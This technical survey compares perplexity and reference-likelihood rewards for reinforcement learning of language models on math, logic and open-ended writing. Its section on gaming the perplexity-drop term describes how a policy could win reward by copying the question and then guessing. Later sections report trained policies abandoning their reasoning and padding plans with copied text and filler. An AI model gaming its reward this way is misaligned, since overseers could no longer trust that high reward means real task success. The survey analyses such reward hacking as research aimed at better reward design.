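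The comparison with two penalties on length alone is a stronger result. One penalty compares a response's length with the group average, and the other does so only among correct responses. With either penalty, average accuracy was lower than with plain GRPO on all four models. On Phi-3.5-mini, the perplexity drop and the two penalties produced responses of almost equal length, between 368 and 393 tokens, but accuracy was 46.2 percent with the perplexity drop and under 41 percent with either penalty. So for this model, at least, the benefit didn't come from brevity alone. Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o label habits such as checking a result or backtracking in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions. These were about as common with the perplexity drop as with plain GRPO, and less common with the length penalties.

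The same Phi-3.5-mini model did badly outside mathematics. On LogicBench, a set of 500 multiple-choice logic questions, it scored 57.4 percent after GRPO with the perplexity drop, compared with 67.6 percent after plain GRPO and 66.0 percent before any training. The gap from plain GRPO is more than three standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. On ProntoQA, which tests multi-step deduction, accuracy was 90.8 percent instead of 98.2. The length penalties lowered accuracy even more on both benchmarks, which suggests that pressure toward short answers was at least part of the cause. On the other three models, adding the term to GRPO raised logic scores in five of six cases. In the sixth, the score fell from 100 to 99.8 percent.

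### The ablation

Han and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with each reward separately. Their plain perplexity reward is $-\log\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid q)$, a confidence reward that other researchers had already used on its own.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.0% | 765 |
| Correctness alone | 69.1% | 1,031 |
| Plain perplexity alone | 55.5% | 1,229 |
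| Perplexity drop alone | 21.0% | 84 |
| Correctness + plain perplexity | 69.9% | 936 |
| Correctness + perplexity drop | 71.4% | 894 |

On its own, the perplexity drop reduced the model's accuracy from 76.2 to 39.7 percent on GSM8K and from 20.2 to 4.4 percent on AIME. Response length also stopped depending on problem difficulty. The base model used about 300 tokens on GSM8K and 1,300 on AIME, while the trained model used between 74 and 102 on every benchmark.

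Used as the only reward, plain perplexity helps slightly and the perplexity drop does severe harm, but the drop is the better addition to a correctness reward. A term's performance alone is therefore a poor guide to its performance as an auxiliary reward. This reversal was seen in only one model, with a difference of 1.6 points, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Correctness anchors the term by putting a price on shortening. For a given question, the expected reward is

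$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p+0.2\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{drop}}]$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Suppose that cutting out some reasoning raises the drop from 0.2 to 0.5. This adds 0.06 to the reward, so it pays only if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than six percentage points. Without the correctness reward, any shortening that raises the drop pays, however much accuracy it costs.

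This kind of anchoring limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. A policy can raise its total reward while losing a little accuracy, which would fit the PPO result on Qwen3-4B, where length fell by 43 percent and accuracy by one point. Shortening also doesn't reduce the reward on questions the policy never gets right, since $p$ is already zero, and the policy may then start shortening its responses to questions it could have solved.

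Training a weak model involves more such questions. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2-2B-VL, a small vision-language model that began at 7.9 percent accuracy. With the perplexity drop, responses averaged 98 tokens, compared with 351 under plain GRPO, and accuracy on MATH was 21.2 percent, compared with 25.3. The many problems the model could not solve seem a more likely explanation than the use of images. Han and colleagues suggest that the term is less suited to problems with images, but they had removed questions with geometric plots from these benchmarks. One of the length penalties produced equally short responses on this model.

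The benefit of adding the perplexity drop may also depend on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, adding the drop to GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 53.4 to 54.1 percent. Without the penalty, adding the drop lowered accuracy from 54.0 to 53.3 percent. Both differences are small enough to be noise, but anyone who trains without a drift penalty, as some do, has little reason to expect a gain from this term.

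### How a policy could game the term

The easiest way to raise the perplexity drop is to repeat the question. With the question in view, copying it is nearly certain, and without it the same words are hard to predict. Bayes' rule makes the point more general:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}v_t=\log\frac{P(y\mid q)}{P(y)}=\log\frac{P(q\mid y)}{P(q)}\le-\log P(q)$$

The sum measures how well someone could reconstruct the question from the response. It can't exceed the information in the question, and a verbatim copy of the question reaches that limit. Since the score depends on the sum divided by the length, the ideal response identifies the question in as few tokens as possible, whether or not it solves the problem. The argument is only approximate here, because a blank prompt stands in for the average over all questions.

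Suppose the duck-egg question has 60 tokens and carries 120 units of information, and an ordinary solution captures half of that information.

| Response | Tokens | Sum of $v_t$ | Drop | Added reward at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 140 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Copy of the question, then the solution | 200 | 120 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Copy of the question, then a guess | 65 | 120 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

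Copying the question before solving it adds 0.02 to the reward and wastes tokens but does little harm. Copying it and then guessing adds 0.10, so this gets a higher expected reward than real reasoning whenever reasoning would raise the chance of success by less than ten percentage points. On a problem far beyond the policy's ability, copying and guessing is the best available response. Clipping doesn't prevent this, since all these scores are well inside the limits.

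A policy could also exploit the blank prompt by starting every response to a real question with the same odd phrase, while remaining unlikely to write that phrase when the question is missing. The phrase would increase the perplexity drop whatever the question was. However, training might soon make the phrase likely after the blank prompt too, and the advantage would then disappear.

Han and colleagues didn't test either strategy. In a footnote to the first version, they write that training on the drop alone "may lead to reward hacking" and that the score reaches its maximum only when $\mathrm{PPL}(y)$ goes to infinity and $\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid q)$ equals 1. The first condition alone is enough if $\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid q)$ stays bounded. They attribute the loss of deep reasoning to this optimum, but they include no examples of the 84-token responses, so it isn't clear whether those responses restate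 the question.

There is weak evidence that restating the question didn't come to dominate responses when correctness was also part of the reward. Responses became shorter overall, and in one of the two printed comparisons, the model trained with the perplexity drop goes straight to the first inequality, while the plain GRPO model begins by writing out both. But Han and colleagues chose those examples to show the method's benefits. A better test would track how many words the responses share with the question during training, or recompute the drop after removing copied passages.

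### Later uses of the same comparison

Later work has applied the comparison to other kinds of text, without repeating this experiment. *MaxIM* (2026) trains models to update a summary as new material arrives. One of its rewards averages $v_t$ over the summary's tokens, comparing their probabilities with and without the material being summarized. The probabilities come from a critic model trained to predict text under both conditions, which should make the blank-prompt trick harder. Copying is still a risk in principle, but a summary that preserves its source's details is closer to what the user wants than a solution that repeats its question.

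*MaxIM* has another reward, which measures how much the summary raises the probability of a separate target text. It subtracts the target's probability without the summary, but this baseline is the same for every summary of the same material, so it doesn't change which summary scores best. In Self-Aligned Reward, the text being scored is the response itself, so the subtracted value differs between responses and changes their ranking.

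*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also scores a fixed target, but for mathematical reasoning. It rates each step by how much the step raises the probability of a target answer. Training a verifier on these scores takes less computation than training one by completing the solution many times from each step and counting successes. Restating the question raises a step's score only if it makes the target answer more likely.

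## Rewarding the probability of a known answer

The perplexity drop does not use the reference answer, so it can score a wrong sum almost as highly as a right one. Other rewards score a chain of thought by how probable it makes the reference answer. These work about as well as a correctness reward when answers are short, but on long answers such as proofs, some have produced no improvement and others have led the model to stop reasoning.

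### Four formulas

After the policy writes its reasoning $z$ and an answer, the program replaces that answer with the reference answer $a^*$. One pass through the model then gives the probability $p_t$ of each of the $m$ tokens in $a^*$. The main rewards combine these probabilities in different ways.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | $\pi(a^*\mid q,z)=\prod_t p_t$ |
| RLPR | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_t p_t$ |
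| Log-probability | $\log\pi(a^*\mid q,z)=\sum_t\log p_t$ |
| JEPO | $\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a^*\mid q,z_i)$ |

JEPO gives one score to a group of $n$ chains of thought, while the other three score each chain separately.

The policy doesn't have the reference answer while it writes, so it can't raise these rewards by copying the answer, the way it could raise the perplexity drop by copying the question. For a short answer, the most direct way to raise them is to reason toward the right answer.

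### Why VeriFree matches exact match on average

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, start from a correctness reward that gives 1 only when the policy's answer is the same string as the reference. For a fixed chain of thought, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\big]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid q,z)\,\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]=\pi(a^*\mid q,z)$$

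which is VeriFree's reward. Take a chain of thought for Henry's question that leaves a 60 percent chance of answering 25. The correctness reward is 1 in 60 percent of samples and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.24. VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but the luck of sampling the final answer is gone, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting training updates never have a higher variance. The benefit should be small when the reasoning already settles the answer. If it ends with "so the distance is 25 miles", the probability of 25 is close to 1 and the two rewards nearly coincide.

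The equality holds only when exactly one string is correct. A checker can accept both 8/5 and 1.6, but VeriFree counts only the form in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues limited the problem by training on about 61,000 questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. When they expanded a mathematics dataset with equivalent forms of its answers, accuracy rose only slightly.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree scored 46.9, 63.5 and 67.2 percent with Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same models scored 47.0, 63.0 and 65.9 percent when trained on the verdicts of a separate 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model. The verifier runs also penalized bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier. The results still suggest that training without a verifier model doesn't reduce accuracy.

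Training on any of these rewards can also directly raise the probability of the reference answer, whatever reasoning came before it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain of thought that ends with seven apples when the reference answer is six. Pushing the model toward "6" after that reasoning teaches it to contradict itself. VeriFree weights this push by the probability of the reference answer, so the push is weak when the reasoning leads to a different answer. The log-probability reward and JEPO apply it at full strength unless the designer reduces it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced JEPO in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, got better results on short answers with a weight between 0 and 0.01. They suspect that a larger weight encourages the model to memorise answers.

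### Averaging over tokens

One unlikely token, such as a synonym the policy would not have chosen, can make VeriFree's product very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares answers with token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. Using the product instead of the mean lowered accuracy from 55.4 to 33.5 percent on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require scientific theorems, and from 56.5 to 34.2 percent on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. Yu and colleagues did not limit answer length, which probably made the product perform much worse than it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

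The mean has the opposite weakness, since it can change little when the probability of the token that matters falls sharply. In a ten-token reference answer, nine tokens might have a probability of 0.95 whether or not the reasoning is right. If the probability of the decisive tenth token falls from 0.90 to 0.01, the mean falls only from 0.945 to 0.856. Small changes in how well the other nine tokens fit the policy's style could outweigh that drop.

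RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtracted score is the same for every response to a question, so without clipping it would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Clipping changes the ranking by giving the same score of 0 to every chain of thought that makes the reference answer less probable than it is with no reasoning. Without this step, accuracy was 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA and 2.4 points lower on Minerva.

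Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average over seven benchmarks was 53.6 percent with RLPR, 52.6 percent with a rule-based checker on the same data and 49.4 percent with VeriFree. On Llama-3.1-8B, RLPR led the rule-based checker by more, 42.3 to 38.5 percent. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that the same method gets different scores in papers that grade answers differently, so small gaps between papers mean little.

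### How well it tells right from wrong

Yu and colleagues also tested how well the reward distinguishes correct responses from wrong ones. They sampled eight responses per question, had people mark each as correct or wrong, and kept 50 general and 50 mathematical questions that had at least one of each. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where ties count as half and guessing gives 0.5.

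On general questions, the rule-based checker had a ROC-AUC of 0.61 and the verifier model 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put RLPR's at about 0.90. For a checker that only accepts or rejects, ROC-AUC is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, a score of 0.61 would mean it accepted only about 22 percent of the correct ones. That fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that the rules miss correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

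The rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics, which leaves little room for improvement, so the probability reward is most useful where rules fail. However, the test is small and uses responses from a fixed model, so it can't show whether the reward stays as accurate while a policy trains on it.

### Probability or its logarithm

Taking the logarithm leaves the ranking of individual chains of thought unchanged but greatly alters how much each improvement is worth.

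| Change in the reference answer's probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| From 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.000999 | 6.91 |

A probability reward increases 100 times as much when the probability of the known answer rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as when it rises from 0.000001 to 0.001. That is reasonable if the aim is to answer correctly now, since the first change adds ten correct answers per hundred attempts and the second adds one per thousand. A log-probability reward increases 38 times as much for the second change as for the first, which helps the policy learn from questions it almost never gets right.

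The difference between probability and log-probability is extreme for long answers. At an average log-probability of −1.29 per token, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10 to the power of −168, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could scale up small differences between rewards, but not after the rewards have all been rounded to zero. The proof's log-probability is −387, which still changes noticeably when the reasoning helps.

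The logarithm also penalises variation between attempts. One policy's two chains of thought might give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, while another policy's chains both give it 0.3. The first policy would be right more often, 45 percent of the time against 30, but its average log-probability would be lower, at −3.51 against −1.20.

JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the uneven policy scores higher, at −0.80. JEPO's expected score is at most the log of the policy's overall probability of producing the reference answer, and it approaches that value as the group grows. JEPO credits each chain of thought with the group's score minus the score the other chains would get without it. A failed attempt therefore receives only a small penalty as long as another one succeeds.

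### Results on short answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on two mathematics datasets with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). Each training step used eight questions, with 32 chains of thought per question. From each response's reward, they subtracted the average reward of the other responses to the same question, without dividing by the standard deviation. They ran each setting with two random seeds.

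They measured accuracy with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 1. They also measured the perplexity of the reference answer after the model's reasoning.

| Model, dataset and measure | Binary correctness | Probability (VeriFree) | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH: greedy | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama, MATH: sampled | 41.4% | 41.4% | 38.4% | 34.7% |
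| Llama, MATH: perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH: greedy | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, MATH: sampled | 55.4% | 53.3% | 47.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen, MATH: perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR: greedy | 28.6% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR: sampled | 28.5% | 28.5% | 21.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR: perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
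| Qwen, DeepScaleR: greedy | 38.3% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR: sampled | 38.6% | 36.8% | 28.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR: perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With greedy decoding, the rewards perform about equally. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward beat the binary reward at this group size, but log-probability scored slightly below the binary reward for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Most of the differences are too small to confirm with two seeds.

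Training and testing both used exact matching, so a correct answer in another form counted as wrong. This makes the binary reward weaker than one from a good mathematical checker. It also means some of the improvement over the untrained models, which scored 10 to 21 percent with greedy decoding, probably came from learning the datasets' answer format.

The difference between the rewards is much clearer with sampling than with greedy decoding. The log-probability models lose between 8.6 and 14.4 points when they sample, while the binary models lose at most 1.4. In smaller runs with groups of four, JEPO had higher sampled accuracy than plain log-probability in all four combinations of model and dataset. The two did not differ strongly with greedy decoding, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worthwhile in their setting.

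### Why log-probability leads to hedging

A log-probability reward heavily penalises a policy for giving the reference answer almost no chance, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. To see how this affects accuracy, take a set of questions on which the policy's reasoning leaves two candidates, a favourite that is right 70 percent of the time and an alternative that is right the other 30 percent. If the policy puts probability $p$ on the favourite, its expected rewards are

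$$\text{probability: }\;0.7p+0.3(1-p)\qquad\text{log-probability: }\;0.7\log p+0.3\log(1-p)$$

The probability reward is highest at $p=1$, where the policy assigns all its probability to its most likely answer, whereas the log-probability reward is highest at $p=0.7$, where the policy's confidence equals its accuracy.

| Training reward | Probability on the favourite | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
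|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (nearly converged) | 0.99 | 70% | 69.6% | 4.0 |
| Log-probability | 0.70 | 70% | 58% | 1.8 |

The example reproduces the pattern in the experiment. The two policies are equally accurate under greedy decoding, but the log-probability model does worse under sampling because it spreads its probability over several answers. Greedy decoding is therefore better for a user who wants single answers from that model. A user who needs a meaningful confidence for each answer has a reason to prefer the log-probability model.

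Part of the perplexity gap comes from chains of thought that lead to different answers, rather than from overconfidence in the final answer. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the reference answer's probability over 32 chains of thought, the VeriFree model's loss (Llama on MATH) fell from 1.97 to 1.32, while the log-probability model's loss fell only from 0.79 to 0.68.

### Long answers and the vanishing chain of thought

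Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the same comparison on two datasets with long answers, each with about 50,000 training examples. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with written responses. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reference answer from the question with no chain of thought.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity, untrained | Probability (VeriFree) | Log-probability | Fine-tuning | Chain of thought before and after log-probability training |
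|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 to 9.1 tokens |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 to 5.3 tokens |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 to 14.2 tokens |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 to 16.7 tokens |

VeriFree learned nothing from the proofs, as expected from the vanishing probabilities. Log-probability rewards improved the model's predictions, but only to the level of fine-tuning, and the chain of thought almost disappeared. Rewarding mean token probability had nearly the same result with Llama on the proofs, giving a perplexity of 3.05 and a chain of thought of 9.1 tokens, while JEPO kept 34 tokens. These lengths include formatting, which accounts for five tokens even in the fine-tuned model.

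The policy raised its reward by dropping the reasoning that the reward was supposed to improve. Nobody graded the models' own proofs in this experiment, so the perplexities show how well each model predicts reference proofs, not whether it can write correct ones. The same caution applies to NOVER and OPERA, which use perplexity rewards for open-ended writing.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the shortening to the untrained model. They generated 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 questions and compared their lengths with the log-probability of the reference answer. Within a question, longer chains tended to make the answer less probable. Pooling all the questions hid this correlation on the proofs, but training compares responses to the same question, so the correlation within questions drives it. Length did not correlate with probability rewards. Yu and colleagues also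 found almost no correlation between length and mean token probability, with an average of −0.06, though they measured it mostly on short answers.

This explains why the chains shrink but not why they stay short. On the mathematics datasets with short answers, log-probability rewards also shortened the reasoning at first, but its length then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference:

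- Long chains of thought may take longer to train, because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. But this doesn't explain why VeriFree showed no similar dip on short answers, and a penalty on short chains should then have helped.
- A long answer may give the model room to reason internally while it processes the answer's tokens. A short answer gives it no such room, so it needs written reasoning first.

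Another possible reason is the way the reward scores a long proof. Each token's probability depends on all the reference tokens before it, so the opening lines of the reference proof soon reveal the method. A chain of thought can help the model choose a method, but that choice may affect the probabilities of only a few of the several hundred tokens being scored.

None of the remedies they tried produced useful reasoning. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the chains of thought longer but made the reference answers less probable, as did a penalty for each token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens. For a warm start, they first fine-tuned the model to predict reference answers after its own chains of thought, so that it was used to having reasoning before the answer. Chains then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched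 that of fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues had a better result on proofs from the same source. JEPO predicted held-out reference proofs better than fine-tuning did, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues also used larger models. Reasoning may therefore eventually help on long answers, given much more computation, but no experiment has tested these differences separately. Even in Tang and colleagues' runs, much of the improvement came from pushing the model directly toward the reference answer. Without that push, progress stalled at a worse level.

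### Correct answers in other words

Gupta and Joshi note that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, where the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference answer is "No". A policy may reason correctly and then assign high probability to "Quantum physics is not deterministic", which leaves "No" with a low probability and the policy with a low reward. Training then pushes the policy toward the dataset's wording even though its answer was already right.

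Their repair, Conditional Expectation Reward, scores the answer the policy actually wrote. It looks at which chains of thought would lead to that answer and how probable those same chains make the reference:

$$R(a,a^*)=\frac{\sum_j\pi(a\mid q,z_j)\,\pi(a^*\mid q,z_j)}{\sum_j\pi(a\mid q,z_j)}$$

With invented probabilities for four chains of thought, three of which reach the right conclusion, it works like this:

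| Answer | Probability after each of the three correct chains | Probability after the wrong chain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (reference) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The paraphrase gets as much credit as the reference because both follow from the same reasoning.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward's average value equals the chance of an exact match, so fully optimising that average would give paraphrases no credit. Their training update does reinforce paraphrases, though, because it treats each reward as a fixed number and ignores how the reward changes with the policy.

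A wrong answer can also earn credit if it comes from the same reasoning as the right one. In one training example with a reference answer of 14, an answer of 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. The answer 13 scored well because chains of thought that lead to it also leave 14 fairly probable, perhaps because the policy often miscounts by one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score to 13 being close to 14, but the formula doesn't include numerical distance. If every chain gave the reference answer the same probability, all answers would get the same reward and the policy would stop learning.

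Xiao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training on general questions, it had a higher average score than exact matching, VeriFree, a rule-based checker or a verifier model, but after training on mathematics it scored about the same as the rule-based checker. The method needs more computation because it scores each distinct answer after each of 16 chains of thought.

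Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, instead add a bonus for departing from the reference. With $r$ for the mean token probability of an answer after the policy's reasoning, their reward is

$$R=\alpha\,r(a^*)+\beta\,\Delta\cdot\mathbf{1}\Big[\Delta\le\frac{r(a^*)}{\gamma}\Big],\qquad\Delta=\max\big(r(a^*)-r(a),\,0\big)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, and $\gamma$ caps the bonus. A policy earns the bonus when its own answer is somewhat less probable than the reference. Huang and colleagues assume that such an answer is probably a valid alternative if the reference is also probable. The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong answer gets the same bonus as an equally probable paraphrase of the reference. The bonus also doesn't help in the quantum physics case, where it is zero because the policy's own wording is more probable than the reference.

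On Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 percent over six benchmarks and RLPR 50.0 percent. Almost all of that gap comes from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Without it, the averages are 56.9 and 56.7 percent. Huang and colleagues report larger average gains on other tasks, with 11.6 points on logic puzzles, 12.4 on programming and 3.4 on writing.

### Adding likelihood to a binary reward

Reference-answer likelihood could be most useful as an auxiliary reward in groups where every response is wrong. In such a group, a fluency score produces full-sized updates with no information about correctness. Suppose the reasoning in four wrong responses to Henry's question gives the correct answer, 25, probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30. GRPO also produces a full-sized update, with an advantage of +1.72 for the last response, but this update reinforces the reasoning that made the correct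 answer most likely. In a group where every response is correct, the probabilities might range from 0.96 to 0.99, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify differences that may reflect little more than wording.

Tang and colleagues combined the correctness reward with JEPO, using JEPO's likelihood-based training only on questions where no response passed the mathematical checker. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 22,000 problems, at least 40 percent of which had answers the checker couldn't verify. By the checker's scoring, the combination improved about as fast as training on correctness alone. It did better than correctness alone when a language model also judged the answers the checker had rejected, especially on problems with answers the checker couldn't verify.

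GeneralThinker also pairs a likelihood reward with a binary one. In Xiao and colleagues' general-domain experiments, only Conditional Expectation Reward combined with a rule-based checker had a higher average than Conditional Expectation Reward alone.

Yu and colleagues combined RLPR's reward with a rule-based one on mathematics problems by computing an advantage from each and adding the two. Accuracy rose from 44.8 to 48.8 percent on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0 to 49.0 percent on Minerva. When the correct answer is 200, RLPR scores how probable the reasoning makes 200, whatever number the policy then writes. Yu and colleagues argue that likelihood can distinguish an answer of 199 from an answer of 1, but RLPR does this only if the reasoning behind 199 makes 200 more probable than the reasoning behind 1 does.

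## Perplexity rewards for stories and other open-ended writing

Tang and colleagues could pair their likelihood reward with a mathematical checker, but a reward for open-ended writing can use only the dataset's example text to measure quality. The systems VR-CLI, NOVER and OPERA reward a policy's reasoning or plan for making an example text more predictable. All three improved on their starting models, but the gains in writing quality are modest or uncertain, and the rewarded text includes copied passages and filler.

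### VR-CLI: planning a book's next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel, using 30 recent books that it was unlikely to have seen. This planner reads a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and produces a more detailed plan, and a second model writes the chapter. Both models start as the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but the chapter writer stays frozen during training. It also acts as the scorer, which computes the perplexities.

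With $q$ for the story information, $z$ for the plan and $c$ for the book's real next chapter, the improvement in percent is

$$I(c)=100\times\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(c\mid q,z)}{\mathrm{PPL}(c\mid q)}\Big)$$

The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05 percent, 0.5 from there to 1 percent, 0.9 from 1 to 2 percent, and 1 above that. Because the training chapters average 2,453 tokens, even a 1 percent improvement adds about 25 to a chapter's log-probability. The lowest threshold requires adding only about 1.2 over the whole chapter, which a few well-chosen words could do.

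Professional writers judged 20 pairs of generated chapters for each comparison. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained planner's chapters to chapters written without a plan 76.5 percent of the time, and to chapters from an untrained planner 64.7 percent of the time. The second comparison isolates the effect of training, but the trained planner had 11 wins, 6 losses and 3 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the writers preferred the untrained planner's chapters for creativity and language.

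Across 60 comparisons, the perplexity improvement had a correlation of 0.33 with the writers' preferences. The real chapters are at least a sensible target, because people always preferred them to generated ones in early tests.

### Copied passages and generic advice

Training made the planner copy more. Gurung and Lapata found that the share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not appear in the story information fell from 60.7 to 29.8 percent. They also print the planner's output for one chapter of *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls* before and after training. Before training, the output sets out the scenes in order and improves the real chapter's perplexity by 1.50 percent. After training, it mostly restates earlier events and the synopsis, then ends with seven consecutive sentences that begin "The chapter ends with a sense of". This output improves perplexity by 2.58 percent,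 enough for the full reward.

The copied facts alone may account for that score. But the reward doesn't penalize filler, so a planner can keep producing it.

In a follow-up, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report that the original reward led to generic advice such as "the chapter is interesting". Their remedy subtracts half the improvement that the same plan brings to $c'$, a random chapter from another book:

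$$R=I(c)-0.5\,I(c')$$

The ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. However, generic advice keeps half its reward. A plan that improves both chapters by 1 percent scores 0.5, while one that improves only the real chapter by 1 percent scores 1. Gurung and colleagues suggest that comparing with other chapters of the same book might produce more specific plans, but it could also discourage true statements about shared characters. They did not test whether readers preferred chapters written with the new reward to those written with the old one.

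### NOVER: ranking responses by perplexity

*NOVER* (2025) extends the approach to stories, translation, social reasoning and factual questions with free-form answers. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ and then an answer. The scorer, $\pi_s$, computes an adjusted perplexity for the $m$ tokens of the reference answer $a^*$:

$$P=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m\,N}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi_s(a^*_t\mid q,z,a^*_{<t})\Big),\qquad N=1+\log|z|$$

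where $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning.

On open-ended tasks, the program ranks the eight responses in a group by $P$. The response with the lowest $P$ earns a reward of 1, the next earns 7/8, and so on down to 1/8. Each response also earns an efficiency reward equal to the fraction of the other responses that are both longer and have a higher $P$. Neither reward counts unless the response has the right format.

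Ranking prevents questions with unusually large perplexity changes from destabilising training, but it discards the size of the differences between responses. The best of eight responses gets an advantage of +1.53 from the ranking alone, whether its lead is large or negligible. *NOVER* also omits VR-CLI's comparison with the perplexity before any reasoning. This comparison would not affect the ranking, but it matters in VR-CLI because the thresholds are percentages of that perplexity.

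The divisor $N$, meant to correct a length bias, directly favours longer reasoning. Suppose the reference averages a log-probability of −1.5 per token after 10 tokens of reasoning, and −2.8 after 200. The reference is much harder to predict after the longer reasoning, yet its adjusted perplexity is slightly lower, at 1.56 against 1.57. The efficiency reward doesn't correct this, because the shorter response has the worse $P$. The distortion is smaller among responses of similar length, since $N$ rises by only 12 percent between 100 and 200 tokens.

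The formula also leaves out the policy's own answer, although GRPO reinforces that answer along with the reasoning. A poor answer therefore doesn't lower the reward for a response with useful reasoning.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge for free-form answers. The stories in the table are meant to help autistic children understand social situations.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Average of seven tasks | Stories | Translation |
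|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.1% | 24.2% | 19.3% |
| Base model, prompted to reason | 34.6% | 33.5% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the references | 38.9% | 37.9% | 23.3% |
| Trained with NOVER | 47.3% | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.4% | 67.7% | 23.5% |

NOVER performs substantially better than fine-tuning on the same data. The last row shows the developers' instruction-tuned version, which was trained on far more data. NOVER matches it on average but scores 17 points lower on stories.

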